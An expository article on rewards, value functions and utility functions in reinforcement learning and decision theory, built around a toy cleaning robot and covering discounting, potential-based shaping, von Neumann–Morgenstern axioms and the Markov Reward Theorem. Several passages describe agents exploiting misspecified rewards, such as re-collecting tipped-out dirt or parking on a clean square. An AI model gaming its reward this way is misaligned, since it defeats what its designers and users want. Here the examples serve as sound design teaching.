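# Reward signals, utility functions and the cost of computation in decision-making agents

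## Rewards, values, utilities and the work of choosing

Reinforcement learning and decision theory are two formal accounts of how an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it, can choose well. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. Decision theory, which developed in economics and philosophy, starts from preferences. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. The two accounts overlap so much that people often treat "reward" and "utility" as synonyms. Both are also idealised in their textbook forms, because they ignore the work the agent must do to find out which choice is best.

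### A robot and three pieces of dirt

A small cleaning robot works in a room made up of a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The robot starts on square 2, and each of the other squares has one piece of dirt. At each step the robot can take one of four *actions*: move left, move right, vacuum the square it is on, or wait.

The *state* is a description of the situation complete enough to predict what happens next, given the action. The robot's state consists of its position and which pieces of dirt remain, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 states. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, which is often much less. If the robot has only a camera pointing at the floor, square 2 looks exactly like square 1 after cleaning, although the right next move may differ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this perceptual aliasing. The robot can work out where it is by remembering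 its *history*, the full sequence of observations and actions so far. Histories grow long, so practical agents compress them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that a compressed history can serve as a state only if it keeps everything that bears on future transitions and rewards. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

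Suppose the designer sets the *reward* at +1 whenever the robot removes a piece of dirt and 0 otherwise. The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t (Murphy and some other authors write it as rₜ), and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, a robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 is planning for an interaction that lasts about two seconds on average.

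The robot has two sensible routes. Going right first, it removes dirt at steps 2 and 4, then crosses the whole room and removes the last piece at step 8. Going left first, it removes dirt at steps 2, 5 and 7. With γ = 0.9 the returns from the start are:

- right first: 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.107
- left first: 0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 2.088

Going right first scores higher for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even though it finishes a step later. (At γ = 1 both routes score 3.) An owner who only wants the room clean as soon as possible would want the robot to go left. The robot is working correctly, but the designer's +1 rewards and the discounting together define a slightly different goal from the owner's.

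A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. When the robot steps right onto square 3, it receives a reward of 0. The value of its new state under the right-first policy is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁶ ≈ 2.34, because square 3 has dirt on it and the robot will reach more dirt later. An agent should choose actions by their value, because if it considered only the next reward, it would have no reason to leave square 2.

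### Why reward and value need separate names

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which adding a small reward for being in a promising state is disastrous. The agent receives a reward of 0 in a common state, −1 per step in a stepping-stone state, and a large amount M in a goal state. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and the goal leads directly back to the common state.

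With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best available. If the designer changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to M/20 = 1 because it leads somewhere good, staying there earns 1 a step, while a full round earns only 21/102, or about 0.21. An agent that optimises the altered reward therefore stays on the stepping stone, where it gets −1 a step by the original reward, the lowest average any policy can get. Marklund and his co-authors prove that in this example any fixed degree of mixing value into reward, however slight, has the same result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

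The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the authors expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and low-reward, high-value states are easy to occupy. The cleaning robot can have a version of this problem. If it receives a reward of 0.5 for every step it spends on a dirty square, and γ = 0.9, then waiting forever on the last piece of dirt is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, whereas removing it is worth 1.

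Reward and value can also be mixed up when a reward function is learned from people's choices. A common method fits the function to choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people judge each stretch only by the rewards within it. If people also consider where each stretch leads, the method can go badly wrong. Marklund and colleagues show that in this case, when the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and data is unlimited, the fitted "reward" is the value function plus a constant.

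### Utility and what the theorem guarantees

A *utility function* gives a number to each whole outcome, which may be a final state of the world or an entire history. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. The numbers are chosen so that an agent prefers one gamble to another when its expected utility is higher.

Why should one number per outcome be enough? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities, and it needs four conditions:

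- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both L and M, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

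Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, give reasons for a slightly different list of six conditions. Preferences should be complete because an agent has to act, and by acting it ranks its options, even if it doesn't mean to. They should be transitive because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be used as a money pump, paying a little for each swap and ending up with the original option and less money. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a coin toss to argue for independence. Heads gives N whatever you chose and tails gives your choice of L or M, so only the tails case can matter to the decision.

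Preferences meet the four conditions if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them changes no choice. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the result in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

The proof constructs the utility function, and a designer can use the same method to find the utilities of the robot's owner. The designer assigns 1 to a fully clean room and 0 to an untouched one, then asks the owner what chance p of a fully clean room, with an untouched room otherwise, would be exactly as good as having two pieces gone for certain. If the owner answers 0.5, that is the utility of two pieces gone. A gamble with a 60% chance of a clean room and a 40% chance of an untouched one has an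 expected utility of 0.6, so the owner prefers it to two pieces for certain. A robot that adds up undiscounted +1s would choose the two certain pieces, because they score 2 and the gamble scores 1.8 on average.

So the sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. Squaring the owner's utilities would keep the rooms in the same order but turn 0.5 into 0.25, and a 45% chance of a clean room would then wrongly rank above two pieces for certain.

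The theorem does not guarantee that a sum of per-step rewards can express the preferences, which requires a further condition. It also does not specify what counts as an outcome or where the probabilities come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, whereas many later theorists use degrees of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. For the robot, the probability could be the vacuum's true failure rate or the robot's estimate of it. An agent can also satisfy all four conditions without containing a utility function, since its actions may come from a lookup table.

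People often break the conditions. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each pair, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

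The wording of a choice also affects what people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The safe programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as "200 people will be saved", but by 22% when the same programme was described as "400 people will die". Poole and Mackworth accept that other theories predict human choices better, but they still build their artificial agents on utility theory because a good description of people need not be a good design for a machine. That seems right, but a designer who interviews the owner still has a problem, because the recipe assumes consistent answers and the owner may not have any.

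### How the three numbers differ

Rawat, writing for economists, distinguishes reward from utility by their origin. A reward is a known function that somebody specifies from outside and an algorithm maximises, whereas a utility describes a person's own preferences and an analyst has to infer it from their choices. Murphy instead stresses the similarity between the two. Maximising the expected sum of rewards, or return, is a case of maximising expected utility in which the return is the utility and the whole trajectory is the outcome. Both accounts are correct, because a return can serve as a utility function but is not necessarily the owner's utility function.

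| | Reward | Value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The latest step: a state, an action and sometimes the next state | A state, or a state and an action, under a given policy | A whole outcome: a world state or a history |
| When it is available | After each step | At any time, as an estimate | Once the outcome is known, or earlier for a predicted outcome |
| Who computes it | The environment or the designer's code; in some designs, a part of the agent | The agent, from past rewards or by planning | An analyst, from someone's preferences, or an agent that plans with an explicit utility function |
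| Does the agent "receive" it? | Yes, at least during training | No, the agent estimates it | No, the agent applies it to predictions or merely acts in line with it |

The entry on who computes the reward lists two answers because both appear in the literature. Murphy draws the agent computing rewards internally, by comparing its state with its goal, and a few pages later describes the environment sending them. The usual convention treats the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the task and the agent should not be able to change it at will.

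The qualifier "at least during training" is needed because rewards may stop once training ends. Rawat separates training, when rewards adjust the agent's parameters, from execution, when a frozen policy runs. If a robot is sold with a frozen policy, the +1 rewards shaped its behaviour at the factory, and nothing has to compute them in the owner's home.

### Three jobs inside one rule

The textbook rule for choosing is to take the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a and evidence e,

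EU(a | e) = Σ P(outcome s′ | a, e) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes s′. The formula fits on one line, but somebody or something has to list the actions, predict the outcomes of each with their probabilities, and score every outcome. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an article of 1955, separated the same three ingredients (alternatives, future states of affairs and pay-offs) and objected that the classical theory makes "severe demands" on whoever has to supply them. He saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out these calculations.

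Listing the options already takes the robot a lot of computation. With four actions per step, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 action sequences of eight steps, and simulating them all at a millisecond each takes about a minute. For twenty steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, and simulating them would take about 35 years.

Predicting the results of actions adds to the computation. If the vacuum fails one time in ten, a plan with three vacuuming steps has eight possible patterns of success and failure instead of one. According to the University of Oslo's lecture slides *Making Simple Decisions*, prediction requires perception and learning to establish the current state, a complete causal model of what actions do, and probability calculations that are NP-complete (no known method for such problems stays fast as they grow).

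Scoring a room seems to take almost no computation when the score is a count of dirt, but it takes more when the objective is to please the owner. In general, according to the slides, finding the utility of a state may itself require search or planning, because how good a state is depends on where it can lead.

When the robot knows its state and the room's dynamics, and the objective is a sum of rewards, it can work out values state by state instead of going through sequences. Each sweep updates 32 × 4 = 128 state-action pairs. But a room of thirty squares, any of which may be dirty, has about 32 billion states. If the robot cannot see which squares are dirty, it has to plan over probability distributions on those states, and Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable". In reinforcement learning, the agent must first gather experience because it does not start with the dynamics.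 The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook presents the field as decision-theoretic planning without a given model of transitions and rewards.

Simon's own example was chess. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching only for lines that led to clearly won positions, instead of comparing every alternative, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

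Whoever specifies the robot must therefore decide what to write down as its objective, which could be the +1s, the state of the room at the end of the day, the owner's ranking of whole histories, or something else. They must also decide how much computing the robot should do to pursue that objective, because every route it simulates delays the vacuuming and drains the battery that powers its wheels.

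## Deciding what the objective ranges over: world states, histories or observations

The designer has to decide what the objective assigns values to before choosing the values. For the cleaning robot, the candidates are the camera images, the actual state of the room, and the full history of events.

### What each choice leaves out

Observations are the easiest to use because the robot already has them. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) compares them with the agent's own estimate of the world and raises two objections to using observations. The designer has to know in advance what success looks like through the sensors, and the agent sees only part of the world. If the robot's score is "the floor in view is clean", it can get full marks by parking on a clean square, even if the other three are dirty. Scoring the robot's estimate of the whole room avoids this, but an inaccurate estimate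 can give an inaccurate score.

Improving the estimate may take work. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that never perceive their reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, which may take considerable time or resources. For the robot, the experiment might be driving back to square 1 to look at the floor.

A utility function over world states covers everything in the world, whether or not the agent observes it, but doesn't account for how the world reached that state. In the comments on *Utility versus Reward function*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, a reader gives the extreme case of a better world that can only be reached by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. If utility depends only on the present state, the agent should do it. A reply in the thread is that utility can depend on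 the entire history of states, and not merely on the agent's memory of that history, which the agent could erase.

In much of the theory, though, a history contains only the agent's own actions and observations. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives each finite history of this kind a utility between 0 and 1. Such a function can penalise a bad route, but it gives the same utility whether a square the robot never looked at is clean or dirty. Each "world" in Armstrong's post contains the agent's full history and everything else as well.

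A utility function over histories also needs a rule for histories that end early. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) addresses this problem while extending AIXI from rewards to general utilities. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and some of those environments stop producing observations. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the utility of a history that ends early includes only the rewards already received, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing part as unknown and assuming the worst continuation. Since every reward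 in this example is at least 1, always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

The utilities should also have an upper and lower limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, for agents whose hypotheses include all computable functions, and under some further assumptions, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. For example, if the k-th hypothesis has probability 1/2ᵏ and gives a utility of 2ᵏ, each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum grows without limit.

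### Converting when the number of steps is fixed

Armstrong asks whether reward functions and utility functions are different. His reward function assigns a number to each history so far, so it can depend on the whole past and not only the latest step. His utility function assigns a number to each world.

If an agent knows that it will act for exactly n steps, its rewards can be turned into a utility function by assigning each world the sum of the rewards along its history. Partway through, this utility differs from the reward still to come only by the rewards already received. No choice can change those, so an agent that maximises the utility chooses the same policies as one that maximises the remaining reward.

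To go the other way, fix any policy π as a baseline. Let V(h) be the expected utility after history h if the agent follows π from then on. The reward for a step is the change in that expectation:

R(hₜ) = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving V at the end minus V at the start. No actions remain at the end, so the baseline no longer matters and V is the expected utility of what has happened. V at the start is a constant, so both agents again choose the same policies.

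The choice of baseline can change the rewards greatly. Suppose the robot has eight steps, and its owner gives a fully clean room a utility of 1 and a room with two pieces gone 0.5. If the baseline is to wait, the robot receives 0.5 for removing the third piece. If the baseline is to do as well as possible in the time left, a perfect run receives 0 at every step. Wasting one step at the start also receives 0, because the robot can clean the whole room in seven steps by going left first. Wasting a second step receives −0.5, because only two pieces are then within reach. Both sets of rewards rank the robot's policies in the same order.

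### When the interaction never ends

If the history has no last step, rewards can still be converted to utility as long as they are bounded and discounted. If no reward exceeds M in size and the discount factor is γ, the discounted sum never exceeds M/(1 − γ) in size, and it can serve as the utility of the infinite history.

The reverse conversion has the extra requirement that the utility asymptotically ignores the future, meaning that two worlds that share a long enough history must have almost the same utility. Even then, the rewards may grow without limit. Armstrong's proof uses an agent whose utility is a weighted count of the times it takes one action. If the weight at step t is 1/t², for example, the total stays below 1.65. But discounting at γ = 0.9 shrinks late rewards much faster than 1/t² does, so the reward for that action must be about 3.4 at step 100 and about 32,000 at step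 200.

His counterexample violates the condition. The robot has a fifth action, tipping a piece of collected dirt back onto the floor, and the utility is 1 if it never does this and 0 if it ever does. The baseline is a policy that is certain to tip eventually. After every history the expected utility under this baseline is 0, so it never changes and every reward is 0. An agent that maximises these rewards is indifferent between all policies, although never tipping has a utility of 1.

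Armstrong concludes that some bounded utility functions have no corresponding reward function. The example proves something narrower, because a different baseline works. If the baseline is never to tip, expected utility is 1 until the first tip and then drops to 0, so the penalty comes at the right moment. With γ = 0.9, however, a first tip at step 100 needs a penalty of about 34,000 to equal 1 when discounted to the start, and later first tips need larger penalties.

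Bounded rewards have a more general limitation. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers goals such as "eventually reach the charger" when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. It proves that no bounded discounted reward, even one that uses the whole history, makes the right policy optimal for every possible set of probabilities, and the proof adapts easily to "never" goals. Suppose one route has a 90% chance of reaching the charger at the next step and a 10% chance of sending the robot down the stairs. The other route is certain to reach the charger eventually, but passes through a door that has a 1% chance of opening at each step. An owner who cares only about eventual arrival prefers the door. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the stairs route is worth 0.9 and the door route about 0.5.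 Raising γ can fix this case, but the stairs route will again be worth more if the door's chance of opening is low enough.

One solution is to average the rewards over time instead of discounting them. The robot then receives 1 per step until it first tips and 0 afterwards, so its long-run average is 1 if it never tips and 0 if it does. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "never" and "eventually" goals in general.

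Another option is to weaken the goal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a discounted version of "never" that discounted rewards can express. Its value is 1 − λᵏ if the first violation comes after k safe steps. With λ = 0.99, 100 safe steps give a value of 0.63 and 500 give 0.993. A robot that first tips at step 501 therefore scores less than 0.01 below one that never tips, so the discounted goal may not match what the robot's owner meant by "never".

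The condition about the distant future matters for utility functions even if nobody converts them into rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call it continuity and show that it guarantees an optimal policy. Without it there may be none. In their example an agent can collect a single payment of 1 − 1/t by acting for the first time at step t. Acting at step 10 pays 0.9 and acting at step 100 pays 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever pays nothing. (Continuity isn't necessary. "Never tip" is discontinuous and still has an obvious best policy.)

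All of these equivalences assume that the agent computes its expectations perfectly, and Armstrong states that he has established them only for logically omniscient agents. A real robot can revise its estimates just by computing for longer. Suppose it estimates its expected utility after step 3 at 0.6 and receives a reward based on that estimate. Further calculation, with no new observation, then lowers the estimate to 0.4. If the robot calculates its reward for step 4 from a baseline of 0.4 instead of 0.6, its rewards over the whole run add up to 0.2 too much.

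### Paying for the change in utility

For objectives about the room itself, the conversion can be very simple. Waiting doesn't change the room, so with waiting as the baseline, the reward for a step is the utility after it minus the utility before it. Over T steps the sum collapses:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_T₋₁) = U_T − U₀

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if an agent cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends, and its preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, then its utility for the trajectory is some function of the end state minus the same function of the start state.

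The robot example shows why the subtraction matters. Let U be the number of pieces of dirt currently off the floor. If the robot collects all three pieces, tips out two and collects them again, the original rule of +1 per pickup gives a total reward of 5. The difference reward subtracts 1 for each piece tipped out, so the total is 3, the same as for collecting the dirt once.

| What the robot does | +1 per pickup | +1 the first time only, for each piece | Change in utility |
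|---|---|---|---|
| Collects three pieces | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Collects three, tips out two, collects them again | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Collects three, tips out two, stops | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Rewarding the robot only once for each piece of dirt also removes the gain from tipping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses avoid repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. In the last row, for example, the robot keeps its full reward of 3 even though two pieces of dirt are on the floor.

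### What discounting does to the difference

With a discount factor below 1, the intermediate utilities no longer cancel. If the utilities are bounded and the interaction never ends, the discounted sum of the differences is

Σ γᵗ(Uₜ₊₁ − Uₜ) = Σ γᵗUₜ₊₁ − Σ γᵗUₜ,

where t runs from 0. The last sum is U₀ plus γ times the sum before it, so the total is

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗUₜ₊₁ − U₀.

The factors (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of the utility at every later moment, with the most weight on the next few steps.

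This explains why the robot went right first. If it never tips anything out, the difference reward is the same as +1 per pickup, so with γ = 0.9 the right-first route keeps its small lead in discounted return. The two routes differ only after step 4, when the right-first route is one piece ahead, and after step 7, when it is one piece behind. Discounting gives step 4 more weight, so the right-first route leads by 0.1 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.02.

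In that case both routes end with a clean room, but discounting can produce a worse final result. Suppose a quick method removes two pieces of dirt at step 2 and can never get the third, while a thorough method removes all three at once at step 6. The quick method has a discounted return of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the thorough one 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.77, so the agent chooses the quick method and leaves one piece on the floor forever. A designer who cares only about the final state should leave the differences undiscounted and set a deadline.

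### Potential-based shaping

A very similar formula does a different job. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task to speed up learning. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing the optimal policies. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step. The only difference from the previous construction is the γ, but it makes the discounted sum cancel again. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the argument. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The 1999 theorem also has a converse. Apart from rescaling, no other extra reward that depends only on the transition is safe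 for every possible task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the transformations of a reward that keep the optimal policies.

If Φ is the number of pieces off the floor and γ = 0.9, removing the first piece gives a reward of 0.9. Every later step with one piece gone gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the discounted sum of these penalties exactly cancels the 0.9. Potential-based shaping alone therefore leaves the robot indifferent between cleaning and waiting. Unlike the difference reward, which can define the task itself, it can only guide an agent whose task another reward already defines.

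Shaping offers a safe way to reward promising states. Rewarding them went badly in the stepping-stone example of Marklund and colleagues, where the altered reward added 2 for every step on the stepping stone. Shaping with a potential of 2 on the stone and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, adds 2 on arrival and subtracts 2 on departure, so staying on the stone still earns −1 a step and a full round still earns 19.

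If the potential changes during training, Bahrpeyma's form of the rule requires the potential subtracted at each step to equal the one added at the previous step. The robot that revised its estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 broke this rule.

The guarantee covers optimal policies but not what happens during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with a limited field of view on two small grid worlds, with ten runs for each condition. In one condition, agents received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but no penalty for increasing it, which is the same mistake as giving +1 per pickup. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and after training they moved in loops in nearly every episode. When the same distances were used as a potential and agents had the wider field of view, their final success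 rate was 97% in the world with a wall and 61% in the world with lava.

But 61% was below the 76% that unshaped agents reached. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, and a potential based on the shortest walkable path did better, at 93%. The straight-line potential also led to more deaths early on, with 53% of episodes ending in lava over the first 500,000 training steps, against 23% without shaping. For the guarantee to hold in tasks that end, the potential must be zero at every final state, including death. Here the potential was minus the distance to the goal, so halfway along the path a step into lava gave an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forwards gave about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, but early in training an agent's value estimates don't yet reflect that.

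### Which form to use

Armstrong advises using a utility function when the ideal outcomes are known and the challenge is reaching them, and a reward function when the best local moves are known but the best outcomes are not. The robot's owner can easily describe a clean room, so a utility function suits that part of the job. "Slow down near people" is a local rule, so it fits more naturally into a reward function.

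If the utility depends on the whole history, the difference construction still works in principle. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a transition as the utility of the history with that transition minus the utility of the history without it. They point out that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to compute this because it generally requires a complete memory of the past. Specifying the utility function may be harder than storing the history. With five actions and a camera that reports only "clean" or "dirty", a record of 20 steps fits in a few bytes, but there are 10²⁰ possible records, and unless the utility function has some structure, somebody has to assign a number to each of them.

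Often a short summary of the past is enough. To enforce "never tip", the robot needs to remember only whether it has tipped before. Alur and colleagues describe reward machines, small automata that keep such summaries and set the reward accordingly. If the designer adds the machine's memory to the state, the reward again depends only on the latest step, but the state space grows. For "never tip", the number of states doubles. Rewarding the robot once for each of the three pieces requires three yes-or-no entries, which can multiply the number of states by eight. The designer can leave out the extra memory only if the owner's preferences satisfy a further axiom.

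## Testing whether a scalar reward can express the preferences

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can express any task as a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" means maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives.

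A scalar reward that can depend on the whole history can express any preferences that meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, because the difference construction turns any utility function into such a reward. The dispute over the hypothesis is about Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step and are much easier to learn from and plan with.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation for ranking policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and giving the robot a reward of 10 per piece of dirt instead of 1 doesn't change what it should do. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. On this view, potential-based shaping rephrases a reward function, like turning an active sentence into a passive one. The designer's question is then whether any reward function can express the owner's ranking.

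### Four conditions, each stricter than the last

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from preferences over lotteries of trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If the preferences meet only the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, every trajectory has a utility, but the utilities of different trajectories need not be related. Suppose the robot drives to the kitchen over either the carpet or the tiles, and its owner wants it to come back the other way to spread the wear. The better way back then depends on how the robot got to the kitchen, so it has to remember which way it came.

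*Memorylessness* excludes such preferences. It requires that attaching the same past to two possible futures never changes which future is better. Preferences that also meet this condition have a utility of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where t is a transition, τ is the trajectory that follows it, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the utility of everything after t. To see why, note that after t the owner ranks lotteries over futures exactly as if t had never happened. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique except for its scale and zero point. So t can only move the zero point, by r(t), and stretch or shrink the scale, by m(t).

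Because of the multiplier, two choices that are each better on their own can be worse together. Suppose a fast, noisy route earns 1 but has a multiplier of 0.1, because it makes the owner care only a tenth as much about everything that follows. A quiet route earns 0 and has a multiplier of 1. After either route, the robot can clean a large rug, worth 5, or a small one, worth 4. The noisy route and the large rug are each the better choice on their own, but together they are worth 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, while the quiet route and the small rug are worth 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

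*Additivity* excludes this too, by forcing every multiplier to equal 1, which leaves an ordinary sum of rewards. The condition compares two gambles that have the same chance of starting with a certain past and may differ in everything else. Replacing that past with another in both gambles must not change which gamble is better. The past therefore can't affect how much better one future is than another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest a simpler check, which is whether the designer can optimise each remaining part of a trajectory separately, ignoring the parts that are already fixed. A task that fails this check isn't additive, but a task that passes may not be additive either.

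These sums have no discount factor. To include one, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the interaction a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, which matches Murphy's interpretation of discounting.

The strictest condition is *path-obliviousness*, which means that only the starting and final states matter. It corresponds to a utility function over world states, which the designer can turn into a reward signal by rewarding changes in the state's score. Chess and freestyle swimming meet this condition because only the result counts, but gymnastics and diving don't.

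The stricter the condition, the fewer numbers the designer has to supply. For the cleaning robot with 32 states and four actions, and a vacuum that never fails, the counts are:

| Condition added to von Neumann–Morgenstern | What the utility is built from | Numbers needed for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | One number per trajectory | 65,536 for eight-step trajectories from one starting state |
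| Memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier per transition | 256 |
| Additivity | A reward per transition | 128 |
| Path-obliviousness | A score per state | 32 |

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues obtain a similar result without assuming that the agent can see the state. Their preferences are over lotteries of histories, and a transition t is an observation followed by an action. The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth axiom if and only if they have a utility of the form

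u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here h is the history that follows t, the empty history has utility 0, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ between transitions.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that adding the same transition t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot's day follows history A or history B, and the designer must add a minute of waiting, with γ(t) = 1, to the start of one of them. The axiom requires the owner to be indifferent to which history gets the extra minute, even if A is far better than B.

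When γ(t) is smaller, a delay shrinks the better history's advantage more, so the axiom gives the delayed history a higher probability to compensate. For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and the wait has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.5. Then A after a wait is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and B after a wait is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The first gamble in the axiom gives a two-thirds chance of delayed A and a one-third chance of B, and the second gives a two-thirds chance of delayed B and a one-third chance of A. Both gambles are worth 4.

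Fixing γ(t) at 1 turns the fifth axiom into additivity, and letting it be any non-negative number turns it into memorylessness. The axiom is therefore weaker than additivity but stronger than memorylessness. Most reinforcement learning uses a single constant discount, which is a stricter condition on the owner's preferences than the theorem requires, because every transition must shrink later differences by the same factor.

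### Different mops in different rooms

Suppose the robot also mops. It visits the kitchen and the bathroom in turn, regardless of its actions, and uses either a red or a blue mop in each room. For hygiene, the owner wants it to use different mops in the two rooms but doesn't care which goes where. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

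Let K(red) be the total discounted reward that the robot earns in the kitchen if it always uses the red mop there, and define K(blue), B(red) and B(blue) in the same way, with B for the bathroom. The choice of mop doesn't affect when the robot visits either room, so the value of each policy is a simple sum:

- red in the kitchen, blue in the bathroom (acceptable): K(red) + B(blue)
- blue in the kitchen, red in the bathroom (acceptable): K(blue) + B(red)
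- red in both (unacceptable): K(red) + B(red)
- blue in both (unacceptable): K(blue) + B(blue)

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to K(red) + K(blue) + B(red) + B(blue), and the values of the two unacceptable policies have the same total. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V, this total is 2V. Neither unacceptable policy can be worth more than V, so both must be worth exactly V. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

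Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help here, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same total. This looser criterion does help with some other tasks. If the owner only wants the red mop used in at least one room, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives all three acceptable policies a higher value than using blue in both. Requiring the three to have equal value would again make the unacceptable policy optimal too.

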